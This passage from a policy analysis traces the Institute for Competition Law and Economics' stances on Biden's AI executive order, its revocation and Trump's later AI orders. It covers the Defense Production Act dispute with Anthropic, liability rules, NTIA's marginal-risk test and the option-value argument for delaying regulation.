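The reach of the DPA was disputed again on 24 February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. He wanted Anthropic to open its technology to unrestricted military use, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

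The next day, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein examined the threat in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). He concluded that Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which is far more coercive than the information power Biden had used. Even under Title I, the law was unsettled. If the Pentagon demanded the existing Claude model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions, it could argue that it wanted the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would look more like a demand for a new product, which Title I does not clearly authorise. Biden's order weakened any argument that the DPA does not cover AI at all, but it did not settle what the government could demand under Title I.

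Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth's threat was also hard to reconcile with earlier Republican criticism of the reporting duty Biden imposed as overreach. The government later used a procurement blacklist against Anthropic, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

It is unclear whether ICLE commented on the dispute, which began after it had published all five of its documents on Biden's order. In 2023, Stout described the DPA as a power to make companies fulfil the government's orders. That description fits Hegseth's threat much better than it fits the reporting duty Stout was criticising.

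## How did ICLE greet the revocation, and what did it want instead?

ICLE appears to have published no statement when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. It mentioned the revocation in a neutral sentence of its 14 March filing on the AI Action Plan, but attributed it to the wrong executive order.

### Two orders in four days

On inauguration day, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110 (item ggg), through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its opening section criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. The revocation ended the reporting duty, but section 705 of the Defense Production Act remained law, so a later president could try to impose the duty again.

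Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed American dominance in AI. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days, which led to the consultation ICLE answered.

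In that filing, ICLE noted a "significant policy shift" and wrongly stated that Executive Order 14179 had revoked Biden's order. The mistake is understandable, because the opening section of 14179 says that it "revokes certain existing AI policies". The privacy group EPIC (2025) had made the same mistake in January. Three days after ICLE filed, Trump confirmed which order had revoked Biden's in a letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson.

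ICLE also attributed its own position to the president when it wrote that the new directive, Executive Order 14179, underscored the need to balance American leadership with "the responsible management of potential risks". The order calls for no such balance. Its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the word "risk" does not appear in it.

ICLE still supported a fair amount of regulation. It asked for federal rules that would override conflicting state laws (preemption) and for minimum transparency standards for each category of AI. It also wanted closer scrutiny of high-risk uses in fields such as health care and criminal justice, and legal protection for developers who followed recognised good practice.

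### How others reacted

Stout (2024) had been similarly restrained in *The AI Legislative Puzzle*, published two days after the 2024 election. He quoted but did not endorse Trump's promise to cancel the order. He saw a chance to start with a "clean slate", but thought it foolish to expect Congress to leave AI alone indefinitely. He described federal regulation so far as "relatively limited", mostly information gathering and voluntary guidelines, which is hard to reconcile with his warning a year earlier that the order could drive small developers out of open research. He added in a parenthesis that the order made "dubious claims of vast executive powers" under the DPA. He gave no argument for this, and his 2023 article had not questioned Biden's legal authority.

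The R Street Institute was much more enthusiastic about the change. It wrote that Trump had "rightly hit the reset button" and called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based". But it expected some of Biden's policies to survive and wanted Congress to decide whether the AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that tests advanced models, should continue.

Criticism from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, was mild. Its chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, told MeriTalk that agencies' work under the order had largely matched Trump's own first-term priorities. In the Associated Press' *Trump Rescinds Biden’s Executive Order on AI Safety*, she said the order's work was complete "whether or not it's rescinded". *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, gives her some support, noting that the Biden administration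 had reported that agencies met their goals under the order, apart from a few deadlines in 2025.

Her point holds for the studies and guidelines but not for the reporting duty, which was meant to continue indefinitely. It is hard to say what the government lost when the reports stopped because, as the Associated Press noted, little is publicly known about how those confidential exchanges worked. EPIC called removing the order's safeguards irresponsible and saw no evidence that basic reporting had slowed the spread of AI.

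### Existing law and liability

ICLE's first choice was to regulate observed harms, using general laws where possible. Stout offered online commerce as the model. Lawmakers allowed online sales without first requiring safety tests or certificates, and relied on existing fraud laws to protect customers.

This approach works for familiar wrongs, since a lender whose software discriminates can be sued under the same statute as one whose clerks do. It works less well for the dangers in section 4.2. Criminal law can punish someone who makes a biological weapon, but the government can't use it to find out whether a new model has made such weapons easier to make.

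In its comments to NIST, ICLE proposed the "least-cost avoider" principle, which puts liability for a harm on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose a hospital builds a chatbot on a general-purpose model, and the chatbot's dosing errors cause $500,000 of harm a year. The hospital could prevent them by paying a pharmacist $50,000 to check the answers, while the developer would have to spend $5 million a year on retraining. The hospital would hire the pharmacist if it were liable, but a liable developer that couldn't strike a deal with the hospital would find it cheaper to pay the damages and let the errors continue.

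ICLE wanted courts to decide developers' liability case by case. A developer would have a duty to take reasonable measures against foreseeable risks, depending on how much control it had over users. ICLE accepted that developers should sometimes bear presumptive liability, but opposed a general rule making them responsible for whatever anyone did with their models.

The law and economics scholar Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that the threat of a lawsuit deters too little when the injurer could not pay for all the harm or would probably avoid being sued. Both problems apply when someone uses a small company's model to carry out a catastrophic attack.

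The principle may also support testing before release more strongly than ICLE suggested. NTIA explained in its report on open-weight models that a developer that publishes its weights cannot withdraw them or see what people do with them. For some harms, then, prevention costs least before publication, when only the developer can act.

### Regulation as a discovery process

ICLE also wanted to change how agencies regulate. Two of its scholars, Gus Hurwitz and Geoffrey Manne, had proposed "regulation as a discovery process", in which regulators start by assuming that they might be asking the wrong questions or collecting the wrong information, or that Congress might have misunderstood the problem. In a passage that ICLE quoted in October 2025, Hurwitz and Manne observe that if customers had disliked Amazon Prime, it would have failed and competitors would have gained, whereas a bad regulation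 keeps the force of law.

ICLE told NIST that agencies should gather information continuously and use it to revise their rules. One method it suggested was the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. It also said agencies should decide how they will use information before they collect it.

Biden's reporting duty had much in common with this proposal. It would have given officials regular information about new models, and section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to keep the thresholds up to date. ICLE could reply that the order did not explain how the reports would shape later policy. That is a fair criticism, although Commerce explained its purposes more fully in the proposed rule. But it is a reason to design the reports better, and ICLE's own theory gives little reason to drop them.

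### NTIA's marginal-risk test

If NIST would not wait for observed harms, ICLE's second choice was the marginal-risk test in NTIA's July 2024 report. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond that of the alternatives already available. For open-weight models, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. The risk is greater from models with open weights than from comparable closed models.
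2. It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, or from AI models outside the order's definition.
3. It comes from future open-weight models and exceeds the risk from those already released.

The risk of fraudulent emails fails the first condition if a closed model writes them just as well as an open one. The risk from instructions for making a toxin fails the second if anyone can find them with a search engine. The risk from a new model fails the third if the model is no more capable than one people downloaded last year, since withholding it would leave the old one in circulation.

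Biden had commissioned this report in section 4.6 of the order. After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It added that a ban on releases would make the necessary evidence harder to collect. The order's process had thus produced a result on open models that ICLE recommended to another agency.

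NTIA designed the test to decide whether open weights needed special treatment, but ICLE recommended it as a basis for regulating AI more generally. Used that way, the first condition would rule out regulating any danger that open and closed models share, however serious. NTIA had warned against a similar misreading, writing that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and that the risks of both need managing.

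In March 2025 ICLE praised the test for avoiding speculation. But the third condition concerns unreleased models, so applying it requires a forecast. NTIA acknowledged this difficulty and warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after the dangerous models were public.

NTIA therefore wanted the government to monitor what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's appearance in leading closed models and its arrival in open ones. Measuring this requires information about closed models, which the order's reports could have supplied. NTIA also recommended compulsory audits of certain closed models, where appropriate and where the government had the authority, and criteria for deciding which models needed testing before their weights were released. ICLE supported the test but not these measures.

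NTIA's report also contained a better criticism of the order's definition than Stout's. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released less than six months after Biden signed the order, had too few parameters to qualify as a dual-use foundation model, but it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. NTIA concluded that numerical measures would gradually become outdated, but that the amount of computing used in training was still a useful first step for identifying models that deserved a closer look.

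### Is it worth waiting for evidence?

The main objection to ICLE's approach is that the first observed harm might be disastrous or irreversible. ICLE answered this in October 2025 with the economic idea of option value. A regulator who waits can still impose a rule later, with better information, while acting early risks choosing the wrong rule and imposing costs that nobody can recover.

A simple calculation shows when waiting pays. Suppose that a rule costs C once adopted, whether or not it proves necessary, and that with probability p the technology causes harm H before anyone recognises the danger. A regulator who acts now pays C for certain. One who waits pays nothing if the technology is safe, but otherwise suffers H and then pays C as well. Waiting is cheaper only if:

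p × H < (1 − p) × C

Commerce's estimate of the reporting burden comes to $5 million over ten years at $100 an hour. If the chance of harm is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, waiting is cheaper when the harm would be below $45 million. This assumes the rule would prevent the harm completely, which greatly overstates what a reporting duty could do. If reports prevented only one such harm in a hundred, the break-even point would rise to $4.5 billion. For comparison, the White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack caused about $10 billion of damage.

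Option value is therefore a good argument against burdensome rules for modest risks, but it is much weaker against light rules for severe ones. Economists have also used it to argue for caution. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that uncertainty can be a reason to hold off on developing a natural area, because nobody can restore it afterwards. Model weights pose a similar problem because nobody can recall them once they are published.

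ICLE denied that waiting meant "doing nothing", and its main example was commercial spaceflight. Under the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the safety of paying passengers until 2023, unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to tell passengers about the risks in writing, disclose their vehicles' safety records and obtain informed consent. ICLE credited this policy with helping build an industry that now has reusable rockets and private space stations.

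The spaceflight example supports a good deal of early oversight. The FAA continued to license launches, investigate accidents and protect the general public. Congress relaxed only the rules protecting people who chose to board a rocket, whereas most potential victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon would not have chosen the risk. An AI policy that followed this model would require licenses and disclosure from the start, which is more than Biden's order did.

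It is also harder to credit the policy with economic success than ICLE suggested. Reusable rockets mostly carry satellites, and passenger safety rules would not have affected those launches. Waiting to regulate can also continue after the reason for waiting has gone. ICLE says the FAA now has enough flight data to write safety standards, yet in 2024 Congress extended the ban to January 2028.

ICLE left some room for federal action on the largest risks. It wrote in *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* that truly novel problems "on the scale of existential risk" belong with Congress, not the states.

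### ICLE and Trump's later AI policies

ICLE welcomed Trump's later policies more openly than it had the revocation. In December 2025 he signed an order on a national framework for AI regulation. ICLE's *Executive Order to Establish Unified National AI Standard Secures U.S. Competitiveness* (2025) quotes Stout as saying it would be "an act of self-sabotage" to let 50 states write the core technical rules. Stout approved of a federal role in setting standards for foundation models, as long as the states kept their powers over matters such as fraud and consumer protection. When the White House proposed a legislative framework the following March, ICLE (2026) called it "welcome" and praised its focus on harms over speculative risks. In *A Sensible Federal Framework for AI (If Congress Can Stick to It)*, ICLE concluded that the proposal "gets more right than wrong".

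By then Stout was also taking the risks more seriously than ICLE had in its 2024 comments to NIST, where it called many of them largely hypothetical. In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) wrote that AI is of course risky and that the hard question is where the risk arises. He thought it arose mainly from access to particular capabilities, so he was willing to consider "know-your-customer" checks, like those banks use to verify clients, for the most sensitive ones. Biden's order had included a version of this idea, identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but those applied to computing power and not to model access.

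Stout was sceptical of a proposal for independent verifiers, government-licensed private organisations that would certify AI systems. The verifiers would need access to companies' systems and the power to withdraw certificates, so the state would still be supervising developers through intermediaries. Companies would also pay their own examiners, as borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt. This is a serious weakness, but it does not affect reports made directly to a government department.

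In June 2026 Trump signed an order on reviewing advanced models before their release. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) explains that developers of the most capable models could choose to work with agencies, including the National Security Agency, for up to 30 days before a release. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Stout approved of its focus on national security and was glad it did not require a "federal permission slip" for every model.

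He also warned that the review could become gatekeeping in practice. It relied on classified benchmarks and final decisions by federal officials, and he thought such a process could "grow teeth later". A future administration might use it to pressure developers over lawful content or to delay tools that people need for defence. He had raised a similar concern in November 2024 about the AI Safety Institute, whose voluntary standards he thought could become compulsory through government contracts and court decisions. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 makes the concern more credible because it showed how far officials might go to change a developer's terms.

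The objection about gatekeeping applies more naturally to Trump's review than to Biden's reporting duty. Biden required companies to file reports but gave officials no say in when they released a model. Participation in Trump's review was voluntary, but companies that took part would work with the government just before release.

Stout's other objection was that models improve gradually at finding software flaws, so a single release may add too little risk to justify a federal review. But small improvements compound. If each of ten releases were 10% more capable than the last, the tenth would be about 2.6 times as capable as the model that preceded all ten. A reviewer who compared each release only with its predecessor might never see a reason to object.

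To support his warning, Stout cited the Clipper chip and the export controls on encryption as examples of security policies that can protect established firms and slow innovation. In 2023 he had presented the government's treatment of encryption as a model of optimism. His 2026 account is closer to what happened in the 1990s and is a better argument against letting a voluntary review become a requirement. It is unclear whether ICLE has commented since June 2026 on proposals for compulsory testing or reporting.
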